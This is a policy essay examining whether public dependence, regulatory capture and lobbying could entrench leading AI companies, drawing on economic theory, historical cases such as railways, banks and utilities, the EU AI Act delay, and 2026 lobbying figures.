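The rise of AI looks like a platform shift in several ways. The two best-selling model makers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were founded in 2015 and 2021. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but Google let a newcomer popularize the technology, which fits Christensen's theory well. According to Mehta's findings, OpenAI calculated that in December 2024 it had about 85% of the US chatbot market and Google's Gemini had 7%. An Apple executive testified that searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

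Intel's fall fits the pattern too. Its processors ran more than 90% of data-centre servers in the late 2010s, but Nvidia now makes most of the chips that matter for AI, and this happened without a court breaking up Intel. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, an example of the political support for struggling incumbents that Frey worries about.

But the leaders of the last era have adapted faster than Christensen's theory would predict. Google put AI answers at the top of its results, and Mehta found that searches in the United States then rose by 1.5 to 2%. Chatbots had not yet taken the searches for products and services that bring in most of Google's advertising money. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the large technology companies grew on the internet's openness, closed off what they built on it, and are now doing the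 same with AI. Three of them control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. Applications depend on their model suppliers. When OpenAI changed how developers accessed its GPT-3.5 model, developers had to make costly changes to hundreds of applications.

Past cases give some reason to think the cloud companies could be displaced despite their stakes in the leading labs. IBM gave Microsoft the contract that made it powerful. Yahoo chose Google to supply its search results in 2000 and owned some of its shares, but Google overtook it within a few years. In both cases, the older company made some money from backing the newcomer but gained no lasting control.

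However, neither IBM nor Yahoo controlled anything that Microsoft or Google would keep needing. Microsoft could sell to other computer makers and Google could buy its own servers, while today's AI labs still rent most of their computing power from their backers and buy chips that few companies can make. If the labs can play suppliers off against one another or build enough data centres of their own, they may overtake their backers, as Google overtook Yahoo. If computing power stays scarce, the labs may keep leading in models while much of their income goes to cloud companies and chip makers.

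## Does dependence on AI make its suppliers harder to regulate?

A government can restrain a leading firm even when no rival can displace it. People who fear entrenchment think this becomes harder once the public relies on the firm, because any penalty that hurts the firm also hurts its users. They expect officials to hold back as a result, which would protect the firm without it having to lobby.

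Several groups could come to rely on AI and its suppliers at the same time. Users might lose the option of leaving, workers might lose the skills to manage without AI, and agencies might become unable to function without the firms they oversee. Savings and economic growth might also come to depend on those firms' success.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organization that serves them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, protest and vote, which he called voice. Voice takes more effort, and managers listen more closely to people who could leave. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, many users objected, and within days the company brought it back for paying subscribers but not for free users, who had no subscription to cancel.

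By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million of them paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. Roughly eleven in twelve users therefore don't pay, so they have little financial leverage over OpenAI apart from the advertising they see.

Large user numbers are weak evidence of dependence. The St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026) estimates that 55% of Americans and 37% of workers used generative AI in August 2025, but someone who asks a chatbot for recipes could easily stop. Users also move between suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that in about a year the Gemini app's market share rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%.

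Users who switch from ChatGPT to Gemini hurt OpenAI but not the AI industry as a whole. If a law restricted every lab at once, users would have no unrestricted lab to switch to, and those who relied on AI would have a reason to oppose the law.

Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's state railway gave poor service despite competition from trucks. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks, and the state covered the railway's losses. Something similar could happen in AI if large companies with their own engineers move to open-weight models, leaving households and small agencies to argue with the labs on their own. But dependence could also strengthen voice, since customers who cannot leave have the strongest reason to organize and demand regulation.

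### Losing the skills to do without AI

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "enfeeblement" to mean people becoming dependent on AI for mental work they used to do themselves. A few studies have measured something like this by observing what people can do once they no longer have the AI.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, either before or after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. But the study did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the fall.

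Randomized experiments have mostly tested people who were still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but in a later exam without the chatbot they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided this harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026), at Anthropic, asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%.

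The student experiment suggests that much depends on how people use AI. None of the studies followed people for years or tested how quickly lost skills return. Organizations that stop hiring beginners can also lose skills, even if no individual forgets anything. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) warns that replacing entry-level work could cut off the learning that young workers get on the job. Governments can also lose expertise for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much US government purchasing, closed 18F, a team that helped agencies build their own software.

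### When the government is the customer

In August 2025 the General Services Administration made deals with OpenAI and Anthropic to offer their AI to federal agencies for $1, and Google soon offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. The Pentagon had already awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The $1 and 47-cent offers cost taxpayers almost nothing at first, but agencies may have reorganized their work around the products by the time the offers expire.

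Microsoft's dealings with the government are an earlier example. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the company had given agencies free security upgrades, which many later paid to keep because switching would have been disruptive. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into officials' Microsoft email accounts, and a federal review board blamed avoidable errors by the company and called its security culture inadequate. The government kept buying from Microsoft. The board had no power to punish anyone, so this is better evidence of dependence among buyers than of a regulator holding back.

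An invented example shows how lost skills and slow switching add up. A benefits agency receives N claims a month, can process H of them by hand, and needs T months to bring in another AI supplier. If a regulator suspends the current supplier, the backlog grows to

backlog = (N − H) × T

| Claims a month (N) | Processed by hand (H) | Months to switch (T) | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 6 | 360,000 |
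| 100,000 | 80,000 | 6 | 120,000 |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 0.5 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 0.5 | 10,000 |

An agency that keeps experienced staff and a second supplier on standby has a backlog one thirty-sixth the size it would otherwise be, and its government can threaten the main supplier far more credibly. But keeping both costs money every year and looks wasteful until something goes wrong.

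The clearest test so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. Dependence did not stop the government from punishing a supplier, probably in part because other labs were ready to take over the work. But Trump gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase the models out, which suggests these agencies could not stop using them immediately.

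The government punished Anthropic for restricting what the government could do, so the case doesn't show that it would act as firmly against a compliant supplier that harmed the public. Many regulators also aren't significant customers of the labs. For example, a state attorney general who sues a lab does not have to deal with the Pentagon's backlog.

### Growth and retirement savings

Soto and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated how much AI contributes to US growth by adding up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers and subtracting net imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of 2.1% annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly a third. In the previous quarter it contributed only 0.14 points, because imported equipment offset most of the 0.75 points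 that the spending would otherwise have added. The estimates are rough because the categories include ordinary office computers.

Investment adds to growth only when it increases, so constant spending contributes nothing, however large it is. A government that relies on AI investment for growth therefore needs the spending to keep rising, which gives it a reason to object even to a rule that would only hold spending steady.

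However, the economy would not lose all of that growth if the boom ended, because some other business investment might return. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, notes that this investment fell year on year for six consecutive quarters up to early 2026, apparently because technology investment was crowding it out. But Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that rising share prices are driving consumer spending, which leaves the economy more exposed than one would conclude from the investment figures.

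Americans saw some of that exposure after the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters backed restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Two days later the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% and seven of the largest technology companies together lost about $1 trillion in value, according to Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*. The index recovered less than a fifth of its loss the next day.

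Trump blamed the Democrats and told Americans that their 401(k)s, or workplace retirement accounts, had fallen as a result. A day later he said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". Anyone with a pension in the stock market now had a personal reason to dislike limits on data centres, and the president was pointing it out.

Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had especially worried investors by promising to halt approvals of new data centres, but she did not give way. On the day of the crash she said that she was not against data centres but wanted the pause to last until Texas had laws to protect its residents (MarketWatch, *What the governor-elect of Texas*, 2026). She had yet to take office, so she had not had to hold this position through a long slump or against a hostile legislature.

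AI companies also depended on Texas, where about a quarter of planned American AI infrastructure was due to be built (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). But they could respond by leaving. Meta's president said that every large cloud company was considering building abroad (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*).

Voters were also rejecting buildings near their homes and the water and electricity those buildings would use. They could do that and keep using chatbots. The elections are therefore better evidence about whether savings protect the industry than about whether people would vote to lose a service they rely on.

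### Are AI firms too big to fail?

A bank is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage that the government feels obliged to rescue it. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government "backstop" for its data-centre financing. The same day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that he expected the government to become the "insurer of last resort", Gizmodo reported. Friar retracted her remark. Two days later, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025), officials said a rescue was not under consideration.

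Democrats objected too. *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, accused the company of keeping profits private while looking for ways to make the public share its losses. With opposition from both parties, an open bailout would be politically damaging.

The comparison with banks is also imperfect because depositors can demand their money back at once, and panic at one bank can spread to others within hours. According to TechStory, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, said that AI firms are not banks. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) describes failure as a normal part of Silicon Valley. If a lab went bankrupt, its creditors could sell the models and its customers could move to a competitor.

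Trouble is more likely to spread through lenders. Axios (2025) reported that Nvidia chips serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans. If demand for AI fell, borrowers would struggle to repay just as the chips lost value. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of "systemic" risk from the AI boom (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*).

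A promise not to rescue companies is easy to keep until one is about to collapse. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and the next day it agreed to rescue the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan. Governments can also support firms without calling it a bailout. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, a campaign page, lists federal investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centres and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. Such support gives the government a stake in the firms' success long before any of them needs rescuing.

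### When reliance brought tighter rules

Dependence does not always protect suppliers from regulation. People depend on electricity companies and banks, which are among the most regulated businesses. In the 1870s, farmers in the American Midwest had to store grain in Chicago on its way to market, and the nine firms that ran the city's large grain elevators agreed on prices each year. Because farmers could not take their business elsewhere, they organized to demand change. Illinois capped the charges, and in 1877 the Supreme Court upheld the cap because the public depended on the business.

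American states later applied similar reasoning to electricity. From 1907 they set up commissions to control prices and make companies serve everyone in their area. But Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, had called for state regulation in 1898, expecting it to come with protection from competitors. Many utilities got exclusive territories and kept them for most of the 20th century. A company can therefore be heavily regulated and still entrenched, as AT&T was.

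Banks have faced both strict rules and lenient treatment. After the 2008 crisis, Congress required the largest banks to pass regular stress tests and hold more capital. But when HSBC admitted in 2012 to failures that let drug cartels launder money, prosecutors accepted a settlement of about $1.9 billion instead of pursuing a criminal conviction. Attorney General Eric Holder told senators in 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, because charges might damage the economy.

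Having several suppliers does not always solve this problem. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its 2002 conviction in the Enron scandal, which left four large auditors for the world's biggest companies. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters, and prosecutors settled for $456 million. KPMG's customers could have moved to another auditor, but many observers thought prosecutors feared reducing the four to three. The same worry could protect a frontier lab, particularly if officials see it as part of a race with China.

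Suppliers can get lenient treatment even when people could do without them. Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The app had about 170 million American users, but a brief shutdown that month showed that they could manage without it. Trump still postponed enforcement repeatedly for a year, until a deal created a new American joint venture. He also credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, so fear of upsetting its users was probably not his only motive.

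In most of these cases, reliance protected suppliers from measures that would have taken the service away or destroyed the company, and encouraged measures that kept the service running on better terms.

| Measure against AI suppliers | Who else it hurts | Likely effect of public reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on one lab | Mainly its shareholders | Little protection |
| Suspension of one lab | Its customers, until they can switch | Protects the lab if switching is slow |
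| Price cap or duty to serve | Investors, and perhaps future customers if investment falls | Increases demand for the rule |
| Safety tests before release | Customers waiting for a new model | Some protection, mostly through fear of delay |
| Limit on training stronger models | Investors and firms that supply the build-out | Little protection from current users, more from shareholders |
| Shutdown of the whole industry | Everyone who relies on AI | Strong protection, however many labs there are |

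Limits on training matter more for AI safety than fines do, and they would leave existing models in service. If labs had to wait a year before building a stronger model, a hospital that relies on today's model would lose nothing immediately, though its pension fund might lose a great deal on its investments in AI companies.

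## Can AI companies capture the bodies that regulate them?

A captured regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense and no longer tries to restrain it. This differs from officials holding back because the public relies on a company, since they may still want to restrain it. The entrenchment argument holds only if capture happens often, and faster than institutions can undo it. Critics accuse AI companies of capture both when they fight rules and when they ask for them, so it helps to know what would count as evidence.

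### Regulation as a good that industries buy

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The state can do things that no company can, such as barring newcomers from a trade. He therefore saw its power as a potential resource or threat to every industry, as *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* recounts. Companies get the state's help in exchange for money and votes. His examples included occupational licensing and state limits on the weight of trucks.

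Industries tend to have more influence over regulators than the public does because their gains are concentrated. If a rule moves $100 million a year from 50 million customers to four companies, each company gains $25 million, while each customer loses $2, too little for most people to write a letter about.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, corrected this account in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). Politicians also want customers' votes, so they rarely give an industry everything it wants. A small cut from the monopoly price reduces profit only slightly and benefits customers much more. Suppose a politician sets the price of a product that costs $20 to make, and customers buy 100 − p units at price p. An unrestrained monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. If the politician values a dollar of benefit to customers half as much as a dollar of profit, the politician's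 best price is about $47. The industry still earns $1,422, or 89% of the maximum, while customers' benefit (what the product is worth to them beyond its price) rises by 78%.

On this view, how much an industry gets from its regulators depends on how much voters care. AI companies may have less room to shape regulation in their favour than Stigler's truckers and railways did, given American voters' strong support for restrictions on data centres in November 2026. However, voters can notice a data centre more easily than a clause in a testing standard.

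### Influence without a purchase

Companies can also shape regulation without paying for it. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the people who know most, and in AI those people often work for the dominant companies. This influence doesn't require anyone to lie. For example, a lab that has spent years testing whether its models help with biological weapons will naturally propose a standard about biological weapons, and the regulator may never hear much about fraud or surveillance.

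Legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" to describe how regulators absorb an industry's assumptions. This can happen when regulators share a background with the industry's staff, meet them constantly or admire them, and eventually find it hard to imagine any other approach.

The revolving door between government and industry could weaken or strengthen regulation. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left for firms defending the accused had been tougher than their colleagues. Lawyers can show their skill to future employers by winning hard cases, whereas examiners who reject applications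 mostly antagonize firms that might hire them. AI safety testers could face either incentive, depending on whether labs hire the testers who find the most faults or those who cause the least trouble.

### Carpenter and Moss's test

Many claims of capture amount to noticing that a company benefited from a rule. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. A person who claims capture should:

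1. give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry acted to bring about the shift, meant to do so, and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' view as it aged. His letter shows only that one man with a stake in the railways predicted regulatory capture, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof of capture.

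The US case that comes closest to meeting the test is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled the routes airlines could fly. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to enter the scheduled airline business and granted none. Even here, Carpenter and Moss consider it hard to prove that the airlines caused the policy. Congress later corrected the policy by opening the industry to competition in 1978, and closed the board a few years later.

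Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, and weak if the regulation still does some good. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Stigler worried about industries that wanted more regulation, but corrosive capture has been the more common complaint in recent decades. Companies can more easily agree to ask for fewer rules, which helps all of them, than for a barrier that helps only the largest. In their book's conclusion, Carpenter and Moss write that the old view that incumbents always buy their regulators is hard to reconcile with the evidence.

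Carpenter and Moss accept that the intent requirement may cause the test to miss real cases of capture. AI companies could also become entrenched without capture on this definition. If a sincere safety rule happened to leave three labs in control of the market, it would not count as capture, but the labs could still be very hard to remove.

### What AI policy experts reported

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation. Most worked in the United States, and four of the interviews were with experts at European or British organizations. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee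 a table of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (deciding which problems and solutions people discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, mainly through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding details of models | 9 |
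| Status (deference to technical experts and famous executives) | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The experts described companies framing regulation as a threat in a race with China, or steering talks into technical detail where officials were at a disadvantage. One former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Stigler's theory would instead put donations near the top of the list. Some experts also named the revolving door, citing a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act, and a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who left for Microsoft. Others thought the revolving door would become a major problem only once governments had rules to enforce.

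Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. One of the three thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another believed large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them nothing and force rivals to catch up.

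Most of the 17 interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. In early 2024 there was little to capture, since no US rules on it were in force. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, and though 15 interviewees included preventing harm, they agreed on little else. This makes the first step of Carpenter and Moss's test difficult, because a rule that looks like capture to someone who cares most about fairness may look like good policy to someone who cares most about innovation.

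Interviews can show which channels informed people notice, but not whether those channels changed policy. The interview sample was small and not random, and the prepared table may have prompted some answers. A more recent project, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles published around major AI events and compared them with the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News coverage has a similar limitation, since journalists can report attempts at influence more easily than they can trace the results.

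### Who asked for Europe's delay?

The EU's AI Act offers a better chance to compare what companies wanted with what they got. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, grade students or assess borrowers. These were due to take effect in August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of a "digital omnibus", a package that would loosen several technology laws. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), in *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 amid 'digital Omnibus' proposal*, reported for Reuters that the proposal came after pushback from large technology companies.

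Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that oppose the changes, compare the companies' lobbying papers with the Commission's text in *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026). They quote requests from Meta, Google and the trade associations CCIA, DigitalEurope and Dot Europe. The law that followed, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), includes some of what the companies and associations asked for.

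| Request | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay high-risk duties until at least 12 months after technical standards appear (DigitalEurope; CCIA asked for something similar) | Delay of up to 16 months for most uses | Fixed dates of December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Pause the whole Act (Meta) | No | No |
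| Stop requiring companies to register systems that they have judged not to be high-risk (Dot Europe) | Yes | No, but they fill in a simpler form |
| Let developers of all AI systems use sensitive personal data to detect bias (Google) | Yes | Yes, where strictly necessary |

The final law also banned AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It softened a duty to train staff in using AI and narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether some products count as high-risk.

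For the first step of the test, Carpenter suggested in ProMarket inferring the public interest from the statutes that elected lawmakers pass. By that standard, the public interest under the original AI Act is strong protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, along with support for innovation. Delaying the high-risk duties by sixteen months moves policy away from the protective part of that aim.

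It is harder to show that companies caused the shift. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards, which tell companies how to comply. The standards were indeed late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. A company could reasonably ask how to obey a rule whose details did not exist. Liberties, a civil liberties group, blames intense lobbying by the US, Danish and German governments as well as by technology companies.

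Companies might have helped to make the standards late, since industry experts do much of the work on them. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested in 2024 that some companies could be deliberately slowing that work, though one interviewee's suggestion is weak evidence. If companies did slow it, industry would have created the excuse for the delay, which would come close to meeting the test.

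Elected lawmakers also changed the Commission's text in ways that companies had not wanted. They kept the registration duty and chose fixed dates. Companies had asked for a year after the standards appeared, but the December 2027 deadline would give them that only if all the standards were ready by 2 December 2026. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) records a final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation with voters' repeated approval is less likely to be capture than deregulation inside an agency. The Commission's proposal therefore gives better grounds for suspecting weak, corrosive capture than the final law does.

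People who wanted looser rules were also dissatisfied. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates, and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought Brussels time. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat the law as a general pause.

The delay is weak evidence about the frontier labs in particular, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models, which cover the labs' main products, had applied since August 2025 and stayed in force. The omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office sole authority over many products that a company builds on its own model. One expert office could be harder to fool than 27 national authorities, but companies would also have only one office to win over. The EU has said the office should get enough permanent technical staff, subject to the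 budget.

The speed of the change fits the worry about entrenchment better than its content does. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act and less than eight months to postpone part of it. The omnibus was a much shorter law, and an approaching deadline pushed legislators to act quickly, but companies that want to loosen a rule may not have to wait as long as people who want to create one.

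### Rules that the leading labs ask for

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already compared political institutions to Treebeard, a very slow creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. He opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier labs, put evaluators inside them and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

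David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is premature by Carpenter and Moss's test, because Congress has not passed the plan and so policy has not shifted, but it could turn out to be right. Wei and colleagues noted that companies sometimes make self-serving accusations of capture. Investors and labs that prefer no rules benefit when people distrust proposed rules. If they blocked a law that would have served the public, that could itself be corrosive capture.

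Whether Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic depends on details such as which labs have to wait. If only the lab with the strongest model had to wait, a 90-day delay could erase its estimated three-month lead over the best open-weight models. If every lab had to wait after reaching the same capability level, the followers would stay as far behind as before.

The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. A limit gives followers time to catch up, but the labs with the largest safety teams would probably pass it first. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring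 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The leaders agree that they want limits but not yet on which ones, so treating them as a single bloc would be a mistake.

A rule can help both a market leader and the public. Philip Morris, which sold about half of American cigarettes, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its smaller rivals opposed the law, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising make it harder to challenge the best-known brand. Public health groups also supported the law, since less advertising should mean fewer new smokers. The company's motive is weak evidence about whether the law was good, and the same is true of Anthropic's motives.

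### Permission to cooperate

Labs that want to slow down together face a legal problem, because US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let labs hold safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

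The subscribers have to show that the companies had an agreement, because merely saying similar things in public is not illegal. The companies also have a strong defence for anything they ask of Congress, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that antitrust law does not punish firms for jointly lobbying for legislation, even if it hurts their competitors. A private pact to delay models would be much riskier, because in 1978 the Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding among engineers protected public safety.

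In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them, and the companies settled. An antitrust waiver for AI safety talks could likewise let labs agree to release weaker products at higher prices, or to hold back a safety feature that only one of them had. But without some legal assurance, a lab that wants to slow down may have to do so alone and fall behind its rivals.

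Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already get one form of guidance by describing a plan to the Justice Department and asking whether it would sue. This lets officials see the plan first, but a favourable answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

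### Who can afford to comply?

Rules can protect incumbents because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A hypothetical safety standard that cost $20 million a year to meet would take about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up making $50 million a year. The start-up would probably sell itself or give up.

The EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018, provides some evidence for this effect. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that a week later websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. Websites tended to keep the largest suppliers, such as Google, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted longer in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

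Compliance is a minor expense for frontier developers. The same $20 million would add about 0.1% to Anthropic's annual spending on computing for research. A newcomer that can afford to compete with Anthropic can afford the tests. The cost matters far more to small companies that adapt open-weight models or build specialized ones, and these companies are the most likely to offer customers a cheap alternative.

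Incumbents can also benefit from a lack of rules. If no public body tests models, a hospital that cannot judge safety itself will choose the most famous supplier, and a careful newcomer has no cheap way to prove that its product is as good. Without rules on contracts, a dominant supplier can make it expensive for customers to leave. A lab that does not pay for the harm its models cause can undercut a more cautious rival.

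Whether regulation entrenches the leading developers depends on the rule, so both arguments can be correct. A costly licence that every developer needs before it can start would mostly protect incumbents. A public test whose results every customer can read would mostly help challengers, as would a right for customers to move their data.

### Thresholds and independent experts

Lawmakers can spare small firms by applying a rule only to companies above a certain size. If the $20 million duty began at $500 million in revenue, the smallest company it covered would pay 4% of revenue and the start-up would pay nothing. But a company just below the threshold would have a reason not to grow past it. The EU's omnibus reduces this problem by extending some small-business relief to companies that have recently outgrown the definition.

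Developers' size is easier to measure than their models' danger, but regulators have to update the measure as the technology changes. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶, and a rule with that threshold would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models if Kaplan's account of their training is right. A threshold based on total research spending would be harder to avoid through better algorithms. Companies will also lobby over the threshold, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to raise the EU's.

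A regulator that can test models itself relies less on what companies tell it. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with funding from outside the industry, and stricter checks on conflicts of interest. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure alone would be enough. These measures have drawbacks. Long bans on moving to industry jobs would discourage the few people with the right skills from joining a regulator, and governments can rarely match what the labs pay.

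The government needs enough experts to notice a bad test, access to the models, and the computing power to run tests that the company did not choose. It can manage with fewer experts than the labs have, because checking a safety case takes fewer people than writing one. In the simple model of capture and correction, such a team would lower the capture rate and raise the correction rate.

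## What did the AI industry's lobbying and election spending achieve?

AI companies and their investors try to influence federal lawmakers mainly through lobbying and election advertising. Spending on both rose sharply before the midterm elections of November 2026. The spending meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which also requires evidence that it moved policy in the industry's favour.

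### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog group POGO. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

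The labs now lobby on the scale of much older companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. The total is $4.4 million, whereas POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the same three companies. The two counts may treat outside lobbying firms' fees differently, since the firms report these fees and their clients may also include them in their own totals.

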